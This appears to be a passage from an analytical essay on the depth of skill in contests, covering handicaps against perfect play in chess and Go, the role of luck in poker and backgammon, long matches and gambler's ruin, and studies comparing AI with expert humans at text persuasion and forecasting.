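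The gap between the best players and perfect play must be measured in stones or pieces to show directly what handicap perfect play could overcome. For chess, Labelle's curve for the value of a pawn can roughly convert rating points to pawns. The 650 to 1,150 points between a champion rated 2,850 and perfect play are worth only about 1.1 to 1.6 pawns. By this estimate, a perfect player couldn't overcome a knight handicap against the champion in a slow game.

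### Why headroom isn't a strict limit

In 2019, Shin said that top professionals would never need four stones against an engine. Mike Novack explained the reasoning in *3 stones handicap against AI*, a thread that Sorin (2019) started about this claim. If the best humans are three stones weaker than perfect play, no engine can give them four, however much it improves.

Perfect play may not be the best way to give a handicap. In Go, an exploitative player might give up two points to reach a position where a professional will probably lose five, but a perfect player would never give up the two points. A commenter in *How much stronger can AI be?* suggests that perfect play may be weaker against handicap stones than people expect, because a perfect player would consider a five-stone game already lost.

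In Sorin's thread, Uberdude guessed that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil", where the Devil is an engine trained to provoke their typical mistakes. Another member, moha, doubted that trickery could be worth two stones against professionals but thought it might be against amateurs. Nobody has built a Go engine that could settle the question.

In chess, a player rated 2,800 might play blitz at a level of about 2,300, allowing for the usual 500-point drop in quality. On Labelle's curve, perfect play would be worth about three pawns against a player at that level. Yet the odds bot Leela beat Nakamura at blitz while giving him a larger handicap, a rook, which Kaufman estimates is worth about four pawns. This was only one match, and the curve is a long extrapolation from weaker players.

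## Backgammon and poker: how luck shortens the chain

A perfect backgammon player would still lose some games to a beginner who rolled better dice. Luck makes the better player's wins less reliable, so fewer steps fit between a beginner and a champion. Robertie gave backgammon and hold'em only 8 steps each, compared with 14 for chess, even though he chose contests of four or five hours. A game can therefore have a short chain because there is little to learn or because chance often outweighs skill, and the two causes affect handicaps differently.

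### Coin-chess

Coin-chess isolates the effect of luck because it adds chance to chess without changing how anyone plays. The coin gives each player an outright win a third of the time and otherwise sends them to the board. If the better player scores p in ordinary chess, then

coin-chess score = 1/3 + p/3.

The score therefore always lies between one third and two thirds.

To score 60% in coin-chess, a player needs to be good enough to score 80% in ordinary chess. That takes a rating advantage of 241 points, compared with 70 for a 60% score in ordinary chess. The 2,800 points between a beginner and the world champion make about 40 of these 60% steps in chess but only 11 full ones in coin-chess. Coin-chess has no 75% steps, because each would require an impossible chess score of 125%.

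Freethought Blogs' *Chess involves luck, and other propositions* (2019) describes a milder version called Rando-chess, imagined by Richard Garfield, the designer of the card game Magic: The Gathering. The players finish a game of chess and then roll a die. If it shows a 1, the loser becomes the winner. A better player who scores p at ordinary chess would score 1/6 + 2p/3 at Rando-chess, or 83% at most.

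| Game | Highest possible score | 60% steps in 2,800 points | 75% steps in 2,800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100% | 39.8 | 14.7 |
| Rando-chess | 83% | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| Coin-chess | 67% | 11.6 | none |

All three games need the same knowledge. How many steps luck removes depends on the win rate used to count them. Rando-chess has 35% fewer steps than chess at a 60% win rate and 44% fewer at 75%.

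Luck also stops the length of a chain from predicting the result when its two ends meet. By the Elo formula, 11.6 steps of 60% add up to more than 800 rating points, so the champion should score 99% against the beginner. In coin-chess, the champion scores 67%, which corresponds to a gap of only 120 points. No single set of Elo ratings can predict both the games between neighbors in the chain and the games between its ends.

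Jerdee and Newman use a general version of the same formula:

score = α/2 + (1 − α)p,

where α is the share of contests that chance decides. Coin-chess has an α of 2/3 and Rando-chess 1/3. Jerdee and Newman estimated α and depth together from records of contests, including fights for dominance among captive mice. They put α at about 0.25 for the mice, with 26.5 levels between an average pair. When they assumed that there was no luck, the estimate fell to 2.1 levels.

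Luck is harder to separate from depth in human games because people usually play opponents of similar strength, so close results could mean either that the game involves a lot of luck or that the players are nearly equal. For the six sports and games in the study, including chess and Scrabble, the data could not rule out an α of zero.

### How much of poker is skill?

Many countries restrict gambling on games that depend "predominantly" on chance. Courts therefore need to know whether a game is more than half luck, but "half luck" has no obvious definition. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, propose a standard based on chess.

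One way to measure skill in a game is to start every player at the same Elo rating and adjust it after each result, using the adjustment size that predicts that game's results most accurately. If results depend only on chance, past wins don't help predict future ones, and the ratings stay close together. If skill matters, the ratings spread out. The measure of skill is the standard deviation of the ratings, which is their typical distance from the average.

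"Measuring Skill and Chance in Games" finds the halfway point between pure skill and pure chance by replacing a random half of the results in its chess data with coin tosses and rating every player again. Any game with a narrower spread of ratings than this artificial game, called "50%-chess", counts as predominantly chance.

An earlier version of the study, *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2017), describes the data, which cover about 4.25 million chess games, 42,000 online backgammon matches and 194,000 poker tournaments. Each tournament was a two-player game of Texas hold'em. Both players paid $3.50 and started with equal chips, and the player who ended up with all the chips won. The table gives the 2017 results for players with at least 100 matches, alongside the published results as reported in Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020).

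| Game | Spread of ratings (2017) | Win rate of a player one standard deviation better (2017) | Spread of ratings (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 188 | 75% | over 170 |
| 50%-chess | 56 | 58% | 45 |
| Backgammon | 36 | 55% | – |
| Poker | 31 | 54% | at most 30 |

Poker, backgammon and most of the other online games in the study fall below the benchmark. Poker involves about as much skill as chess with three quarters of the results replaced by coin tosses. Coin-chess replaces two thirds, so it would involve slightly more skill than poker. The card game skat also falls below the benchmark, although German courts treat it as a game of skill and poker as a game of chance.

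Skill still matters in all these games. Duersch and colleagues found that players' past results significantly predicted their next result in every game, including poker.

The 50% line is less natural than it sounds, because replacing half the chess results with coin tosses reduces the spread of ratings by much more than half, from 188 points to 56. One reason is that no one can score above 75% in 50%-chess, so even an enormous difference in skill produces a rating gap of at most 191 points. A version of Tetris therefore passed as a game of skill with a spread of 85 points, less than half that of chess.

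The spread also depends on who plays and how often. When the 2017 study included every player, the spread for poker was only 6 points, largely because the typical player had entered a single tournament and their rating had hardly changed from its starting value. The ranking of poker and backgammon below 50%-chess is more reliable than the exact distances between them.

Chess isn't a perfect standard of pure skill. Robertie's *Luck in Chess* describes the players as searching a tree of possible moves at different speeds, with the weaker player sometimes finding the right path almost by accident. Duersch and colleagues reply that a purer standard would set a higher benchmark, so poker would still fall short.

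### One game or a year of games

A more serious objection is that these figures describe a single contest. Professional poker players care about their results over a year, and courts could reasonably do the same. According to Heidelberg University, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent needs to play about 100 games to have a 75% chance of winning more of them than the opponent. Luck matters less as the number of games grows, so a game decided mostly by chance over one evening can be decided mostly by skill over a year.

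This helps explain how poker professionals can exist. Duersch and colleagues point out that professionals often play many hours a day, with several games running at once, and look for weak opponents. Chess players usually prefer opponents near their own level, but a poker player makes the most money from the worst player available.

The length of a single tournament matters too. In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, Lambrecht (2020) compared regular hold'em tournaments, in which each player starts with 1,500 chips, with "hyper turbo" tournaments, in which each starts with 500. The compulsory bets are the same size in both, so hyper turbo tournaments usually end after fewer hands. For each format, Lambrecht used the ratings to estimate how often a player from the top 1% would beat one from the bottom 1%, counting only players with at least 25 matches.

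| Format | Top 1% against bottom 1% | Tournaments needed for a 75% chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em, regular | 66.9% | 5 |
| Texas hold'em, hyper turbo | 54.4% | 59 |
| Omaha hold'em, regular | 68.8% | 3 |
| Omaha hold'em, hyper turbo | 55.4% | 39 |

The format matters far more than the game, even though Omaha gives each player four private cards instead of two, which makes the decisions more complicated. Hyper turbo tournaments allow less time for each decision, so some of the difference between formats may come from hurried play.

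None of these pairings contains even one 75% step, which is hard to reconcile with Robertie's 8 steps for hold'em, even allowing for his longer contests. His chain also runs from an absolute beginner to the best player in the world, while Lambrecht's covers people who kept paying to play online.

### Skill and luck as separate quantities

Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist who wrote *The Success Equation* (2012), places activities on a continuum from pure luck to pure skill. Roulette is at the luck end, and professional sports fall at various points along the continuum. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, his test for skill is whether a player can lose on purpose, which nobody can do at roulette.

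Mauboussin places a sport on the continuum by comparing the spread of teams' winning percentages with the spread that coin tosses would produce. If a team has an even chance in each of n games, the variance of its winning percentage is 0.25/n. Dividing this by the observed variance gives the share due to luck. Coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points over a 16-game National Football League (NFL) season and 5.5 points over 82 basketball games.

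This method makes football look lucky partly because its season is short. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, measured luck in single games instead. They defined it as the share of the variation in performance that comes from a team's ups and downs rather than from lasting differences between teams. Averaged over the seasons they studied, luck's share was lowest in football, at 69%, compared with 73% in basketball, 87% in ice hockey and 90% in baseball.

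By the same measure, luck made up 64% of the variation in top-level chess and 59% in professional Go. Neither game has dice, but a player's form varies from day to day and nobody can calculate everything. Gilbert and Wells conclude that chess has slightly more luck than Go at the top level, if the two groups of players are comparable.

Garfield treats luck and skill as separate quantities, not as opposite ends of one line. A game can have a lot of both, like poker, or little of either, like tic-tac-toe. Rando-chess, for example, has more luck than chess but takes just as long to master. Gilbert and Wells similarly distinguish skill from the *returns to skill*, meaning how much differences in skill among players affect their results.

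The dice in backgammon may shorten the chain of players while giving each of them more to learn. Freethought Blogs argues that players of a game with dice or cards must weigh many possible outcomes of each move and handle a wider range of positions. They also learn more slowly because a good decision can lead to a bad result.

### The paradox of skill

Luck can matter more as players get better. Mauboussin calls this the *paradox of skill*, and told Knowledge at Wharton that he got the idea from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould asked why no major league baseball player had batted over .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. He concluded that better recruiting and coaching had made players more alike, so fewer stood far above the rest.

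Suppose a result is the sum of independent skill and luck, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck then accounts for half the variance in results, or 100 out of 200. If everyone improves and the standard deviation of skill falls to 5 points while that of luck stays the same, luck accounts for 80%, or 100 out of 125. Mauboussin and Callahan (2020), in *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion*, give the extreme case of two excellent tennis players with identical skill, whose results against each other would look random.

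Poker offers weak support. In hyper turbo hold'em, Lambrecht found a slightly narrower spread of ratings in $60 tournaments (4.8 points) than in $3.50 ones (5.4 points). Players who risk more money are probably more experienced and closer to each other in strength.

The paradox concerns how similar the competitors are, not how much skill the game allows. Two grandmasters may trade wins almost at random, but either would beat nearly any amateur. Unpredictable results among experts are therefore poor evidence that a much stronger newcomer would do no better than they do. The newcomer's advantage would depend on how much better than those experts it is possible to play, and on how often chance decides the result regardless of skill.

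### What luck does to a handicap

Suppose Anna gives Ben a knight in coin-chess. The missing knight and her extra skill both matter only if the coin toss leads to a game of chess, so she scores 50% overall exactly when she would score 50% in chess. The handicap that gives Anna an even chance is therefore the same in both games, even though coin-chess has less than a third as many 60% steps as chess.

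This changes if "overcoming" a handicap means something other than reaching 50%. The table gives the largest handicap, in chess rating points, at which Anna can still reach a given score if her chess rating is 600 points higher than Ben's.

| Score Anna needs | Largest handicap in chess | Largest handicap in coin-chess |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 750 | unlimited |
| 35% | 710 | 1,110 |
| 50% | 600 | 600 |
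| 65% | 490 | 90 |
| 75% | 410 | impossible even with no handicap |

Luck helps whichever player is behind once both skill and the handicap are counted. If the handicap outweighs Anna's skill, the coin gives her a chance she wouldn't have in chess. If her skill outweighs the handicap, the coin takes away some of her advantage. In a game without a handicap, luck helps the weaker player, so it partly replaces one. In *Volatility in Game Design* (2012), the game designer James Ernest recommends randomness partly because it lets people play against a wider range of opponents.

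Players can often choose how large a role luck plays. Mauboussin advises favorites to simplify a contest and underdogs to complicate it. The chess odds bots complicate their games as underdogs would, even though they are the stronger players.

Luck does reduce the handicap that skill can overcome if the handicap affects the lucky part of the game. Suppose the coin favors Ben, so that he wins outright half the time, Anna wins outright one time in six, and they play chess the rest of the time. Anna would have to win every chess game to score 50%. If the coin favored Ben slightly more, even a perfect player in her place would score less than 50%.

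Poker chips work somewhat like this. If two equally good players play until one has all the chips, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the chips at the start. For unequal players, a simple random-walk model gives

chance of winning = (1 − r^(−2x)) / (1 − r^(−2)),

where x is the better player's share of the chips and r is that player's odds of winning when the chips are equal. In Lambrecht's regular hold'em tournaments, the odds for the top 1% against the bottom 1% are about 2 to 1. By this formula, the better player could start with 34% of the chips and still have an even chance. In a hyper turbo tournament, the same player would need about 46%.

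The model assumes that the better player's edge is the same at every stack size, which is only roughly true. The best player in the world could presumably start with less than 34% of the chips against a complete beginner. But players of similar rank can overcome only a much smaller shortage of chips in the faster format, where they have fewer hands to use their skill.

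## Long contests: how small advantages add up

An edge that hardly shows in one round can decide a match of several hundred.

In a best-of-nine chess match, the first player to win five games wins. If we ignore draws, a player needs only about a 54% chance in each game to win 60% of these matches. That takes a rating advantage of about 28 points, compared with 70 for a 60% chance in a single game. If we divide the 2,800 points between a beginner and the world champion into steps at which the stronger player wins 60% of the time, we get about 100 steps for best-of-nine matches but only 40 for single games.

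### Why the edge outgrows the luck

Suppose Anna has a 55% chance of winning each round against Ben. On average she wins 55 of every 100 rounds and he wins 45, so her expected lead after n rounds is 0.1n. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of her lead grows more slowly, at about √n.

| Rounds | Anna's expected lead | Standard deviation | Chance that Anna is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
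| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 98% |

The last column counts a tie as half a win. Playing four times as many rounds quadruples the expected lead but only doubles the effect of luck. A player with half of Anna's edge would therefore need four times as many rounds to have the same chance of winning.

A match of n games multiplies small rating gaps by only about 0.8√n. A reader of *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* suggested ranking games by their rating range per unit of time, so that deca-chess would no longer count as deeper than chess. Because the gaps grow more slowly than playing time, this would make deca-chess look much shallower than chess, so the square root of the time is a better divisor.

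### Tennis: from points to matches

Tennis is a good test because each match has many points and official statistics record who won them. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026) calculates how often a player wins a match if points are independent and the player has the same chance of winning each one.

| Format | Average points in an even match | Matches won with 52% per point | Matches won with 54% per point |
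|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, best of five sets | 272 | 75% | 91% |
| Volleyball | 177 | 70% | 85% |
| Badminton | 93 | 65% | 79% |
| Table tennis, best of five games | 78 | 64% | 77% |

A 52% chance of winning each point is an edge of only about 14 rating points, but over five sets it becomes a 75% chance of winning the match. For nearly equal players, each percentage point added to the chance of winning a point adds about √(2N/π) percentage points to the chance of winning the match, where N is the average number of points in an even match. The same formula applies if the players play N points and count who won more, and it is accurate to within 5% for all six formats in the study, so the division into games and sets has little effect.

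Roger Federer won 54.1% of his points and 81.7% of his matches. The model predicts that a player with that share of points would win 86% of three-set matches and 91% of five-set matches. Martín and colleagues explain that his 54% is an average over opponents of very different strength. The extra points he won against weak players added few victories, since he would have beaten them anyway.

Points in real matches are nearly independent. In men's professional tennis from 1991 to 2025, the player who won fewer points won 4.7% of matches, compared with 4.0% in the model. This 16% excess falls to 5% once the model accounts for the serve. A few players benefited from the timing of their points. Fabio Fognini won 49.4% of his points but 51.2% of his matches, mostly by winning close sets and losing others heavily.

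### How many poker hands it takes

Luck has a much larger effect on a hand of poker than on a point of tennis. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analyzed 456 million results from a year of online hold'em, counting each hand once for every player in it. The researchers identified the best and worst 1% of regular players in the first six months, then compared random samples of hands that the two groups played in the next six.

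The better group was behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. It took 1,471 hands for the better group to be ahead 75% of the time. At that point its expected lead was about 310 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit), with a standard deviation of about 460. Because the researchers drew hands at random, the simulation leaves out losing streaks in which a player gets upset and plays worse.

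The gap between these two groups, 21 big blinds per 100 hands, was also unusually large. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The benchmark's program beat Slumbot, a former computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1 after 150,000 hands. After 100,000 hands, the margin of error would have been about 5, as large as a strong professional's edge.

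In poker matches between people and programs, even a large margin can be hard to distinguish from luck. The program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. That is a huge margin by professional standards, yet *AIVAT* (2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four top players by a statistically significant margin over 120,000 hands in 2017.

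### How often the best team wins

*How often does the best team win* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used betting odds from about a decade of games to estimate the strength of every team in four American leagues, then simulated games between random pairs of teams at neutral venues. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball.

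A best-of-seven series raises the better team's chance of winning from 67% to 83% in basketball, but only from 56% to 63% in baseball. Two baseball teams would have to play about 63 games for the better one to have an 83% chance. Lopez and colleagues simulated entire playoffs and similarly found that baseball would need series of about 75 games for its stronger teams to win as reliably as basketball's do.

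Individual baseball games are more random than football games, but baseball's long regular season partly makes up for this. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team finishes with the best record 31% of the time in baseball, which has 162 games, and 30% of the time in football, which then had 16.

### A one-time head start

Deca-chess shows that a longer contest doesn't help a player overcome a handicap that applies in every round. But suppose Ben starts a match against Anna with two wins. In a best-of-nine match, Anna needs about a 64% chance of winning each game, or a rating advantage of 97 points, to have an even chance of winning the match. In a best-of-99 match she needs only 51%, or 7 points, because her advantage adds up over more games while Ben's head start stays the same. With a fixed head start like this, repetition both lengthens the skill chain and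 lets a better player overcome a larger disadvantage.

### Gambler's ruin

A player who starts with few resources may run out before a small edge has time to matter. The *gambler's ruin* formula, which also underlies the random-walk model of poker chips, gives the chance of avoiding this. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives it for a player who starts with i of the N units in play. In each round the player wins one unit with probability p or loses one with probability q = 1 − p, until one side has everything. The player's chance of ending up with all N units is

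P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

If p is exactly 0.5, this becomes i/N.

Sigman proves the formula by considering the first round. The chance of winning from i units equals p times the chance from i + 1 units plus q times the chance from i − 1. So each additional unit improves the player's chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it. Adding these gains gives the formula.

If Anna starts with 5 of 100 units, she wins everything 5% of the time at p = 0.50, 18% at p = 0.51 and 63% at p = 0.55. At p = 0.55 the contest lasts about 580 rounds on average.

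Once Anna has a solid edge, the size of her opponent's stake hardly matters. At p = 0.55, if she starts with 5 units, her chance of winning is 63% whether her opponent has 95 units or 995, because nearly all the danger comes early, while a short run of losses can still ruin her. Her own starting stake matters much more. With one unit her chance would be 18%, and with ten it would be 87%.

### Higher stakes and earlier deadlines

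Anna's 63% chance depends on three assumptions: the stakes are small and equal, the rounds are independent with the same p throughout, and the richer side can't force one large bet. The next table shows what happens if the stakes rise. Anna still starts with 5 of 100 units, and in the last row the players always bet as much as the poorer of the two has left.

| Stake per round | p = 0.51 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 |
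|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 5 units | 7% | 19% | 33% |
| Everything the poorer player has | 5% | 8% | 12% |

At the highest stakes, Anna has to win the first four rounds to stay in the game. Even a 60% chance of winning each round then gives her little more than twice the chance she would have with no skill advantage.

For a gambler trying to reach a target, Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* defines *bold play* as staking as much as possible and *timid play* as staking the minimum. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* studies a game in which both players choose their bets. In the equilibrium it finds, the disadvantaged player bets boldly, the favored player bets timidly, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Anna should therefore want small stakes and Ben large ones, and the outcome may depend on which of them can set the stakes.

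*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives an example of the same choice in sport. A player can take ten shots worth two points or ten harder shots worth three. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, both plans average 12 points, but the total from three-point shots varies more. A player who needs 18 points to win has a 17% chance with the three-point shots and 5% with the two-point shots. If 8 points are enough, the two-point shots are better, winning 95% of the time compared with 83%. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) adds that an underdog should sometimes accept a lower average score to get more variation.

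The richer side can also win by ending the contest early. At p = 0.55, Anna gains one unit every ten rounds on average, so she needs about 450 rounds to get from 5 units to 50. If the contest stops after 100 rounds and whoever has more units wins, her chance is well below one in a thousand. She would then do better with large stakes, even though small stakes are best for her when there is no deadline.

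### When a lead changes the odds

The formula also assumes that Anna's chance of winning a round stays the same however little she has left, but in many contests the chance falls as a player's resources shrink. A chess player who has lost material has fewer pieces with which to create problems, and a company that has lost money may have to give up its best projects.

Suppose Anna has a 55% chance of winning each round when she has at least ten units, but only 45% when she has fewer. If she starts with 5 of the 100 units, her chance of winning everything is 14%, compared with 63% if she had a 55% chance in every round. Early losses can therefore cancel most of the benefit of being the better player, even if the disadvantage disappears as soon as she gets back to ten units.

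*The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) describes a test on World Poker Tour final tables in which players with few chips won slightly less often than their share of the chips would predict. Having few chips may limit a player's options, but the better players may also have already collected more of the chips.

Advantages can also compound. If both sides reinvest what they have and Anna's resources grow 1% faster per round than Ben's, she catches up from 5 units against 95 in about 300 rounds. But if Ben's greater wealth lets him grow faster than Anna, the gap widens even though she makes better decisions.

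However, the gap between good and bad players can seem to grow when it barely changes. Potter van Loon and colleagues at first found signs that this gap increased among poker players from one half-year to the next, partly because players who lost early ran out of money and stopped before they could improve their average. When the researchers compared equal numbers of hands, the differences in skill stayed nearly constant.

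Sports leagues deliberately limit compounding. Most give their weakest teams the best chance of an early pick among new players, which is probably one reason strong teams drift back toward the average. Lopez and colleagues estimate that between 31% and 46% of a team's advantage disappears from one season to the next, depending on the league, with 38% in baseball and basketball. At that rate, if a team made the same improvement every year, its lead over the average would never exceed about 2.6 times one year's improvement.

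## Persuasion and forecasting: how wide the range of skill is outside games

Persuading people and predicting events both help anyone trying to gain power, and researchers have measured both well enough to compare ordinary people, experts and AI. Neither activity has a standard rating scale. There may also be no opponent to beat, because a persuader mostly has to overcome a listener's existing opinions, and a forecaster has to predict events. But we can still ask how much better the best people are than ordinary ones, and how much room for improvement remains.

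### Changing minds by text

AI has only recently become more persuasive than people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

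The human persuaders included 132 randomly chosen online workers, 87 of the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 such workers, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

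| Persuader | Points of opinion change, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters moved it 3.6 points more than random workers did, and AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. The best individual moved it by an estimated 9.9 points, about 3 points less than AI.

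Individuals within each group differed little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If random workers vary by that much, the top tenth should be about 1.2 points better than average, but the tournament winners were 2.5 points better. The winners had practiced more and earned more, which may explain some of the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also handicapped the AI by making it write about as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it replied almost instantly, with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With the handicap, the AI lost 4.2 points and only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from writing more and faster.

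The same comparison suggests that persuasiveness may have a ceiling. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims across all the groups, whether or not the claims were accurate. If that pattern continued, tripling the number of claims again might add another four points, but participants would have to read more than 5,000 words instead of about 1,800, and many would presumably stop.

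In the fourth experiment, an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

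These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of an AI conversation's effect remained after one month.

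### Getting people to listen

Researchers paid people to take part in the conversations in those experiments, and a field experiment shows how much this matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

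Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A covert persuader has to wait for a suitable conversation, and people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

Campaigns also have difficulty getting people to engage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% replied.

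Even if the chatbot had moved every one of those people by 13 points, the average effect across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. A random online worker could have matched that by having full conversations with 5% of the same voters. Being able to talk with more voters can therefore easily outweigh the whole measured gap in persuasiveness between an ordinary person and AI.

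Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect an election.

### A rough count of steps in persuasion

To count steps, suppose two persuaders each talk to different people drawn at random from the same population, and whoever changes opinions more on average wins. The margins of error in the Hackenburg study imply that opinion change varied between conversations with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With one conversation each, AI would beat a random online worker only about 61% of the time, so they are about one 60% step apart.

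With 100 conversations each, luck matters much less, and a lead of 1.9 points is enough to win 75% of contests.

| Range | Points | 75% steps |
|---|---|---|
| No effect to random online worker | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random online worker to elite debater | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Elite debater to AI | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Whole range | 12.9 | 6.8 |

That is a little less than Robertie's count for backgammon. With 400 conversations each, the count would double and persuasion would look about as deep as chess. The total therefore depends mainly on the choice of 100 conversations, but the relative sizes of the gaps between persuaders don't depend on it. AI is about as far above elite debaters as a random worker is above someone who persuades nobody. Making the AI write like a person lowers it by about 2.2 steps on this scale.

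A proper count would require far more conversations per persuader. The random workers averaged about eight each, too few to separate talent from luck. Researchers would also need to publish the spread of results between individual conversations, include people who are bad at persuading, and choose a realistic contest length, such as an election campaign. Most importantly, they would need to have persuaders argue against each other in front of the same audience. The study measured each persuader alone, but opponents in an election respond to each other, and nobody knows whether that would widen or narrow the gaps between persuaders.

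### Forecasters and the best machines

Forecasting has a clearer standard, since we eventually learn who was right. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with the public and with *superforecasters*, people who have consistently beaten others in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. The public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier,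 when it ranked ahead of every model. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a typical individual would probably have done worse.

Models were improving by about 0.016 a year and closed the remaining gap within months. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

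The benchmark now uses the *Brier Index*, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, Lightning Rod reports overall scores that month of 69.3 for superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own system in the contest.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems rely on market prices and will follow a market when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

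Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of old predictions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The top four individuals were all human, though. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus tournament, AI agents held five of the top ten places on August 20, including first.

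AI is about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and it is clearly better at persuading people by text than the best humans tested so far.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

Some of a forecaster's error is unavoidable. If an event has a true probability p, given everything anyone could know in advance, and a forecaster says q, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

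The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and the second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with an 80% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average. Someone who says 60% is badly wrong about the odds but still averages 0.20.

The superforecasters' 0.081 combines both parts, and nobody knows the proportions. If their forecasts were already as good as possible, the questions were about as uncertain as events with a 91% chance of happening. If not, a better score is possible, but the benchmark can't show that until someone achieves one.

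Market prices may be about as accurate as forecasts can get in practice. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found no forecaster that clearly beat the market price. Prices may already reflect most of what anyone can know, or too few questions may have been resolved to show a small advantage. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 questions.

Unavoidable uncertainty also makes tournament results more random. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed over 50 questions against one with substantial random noise in its forecasts. The noisy forecaster won 24% of the time, so the gap between them was about one 75% step.

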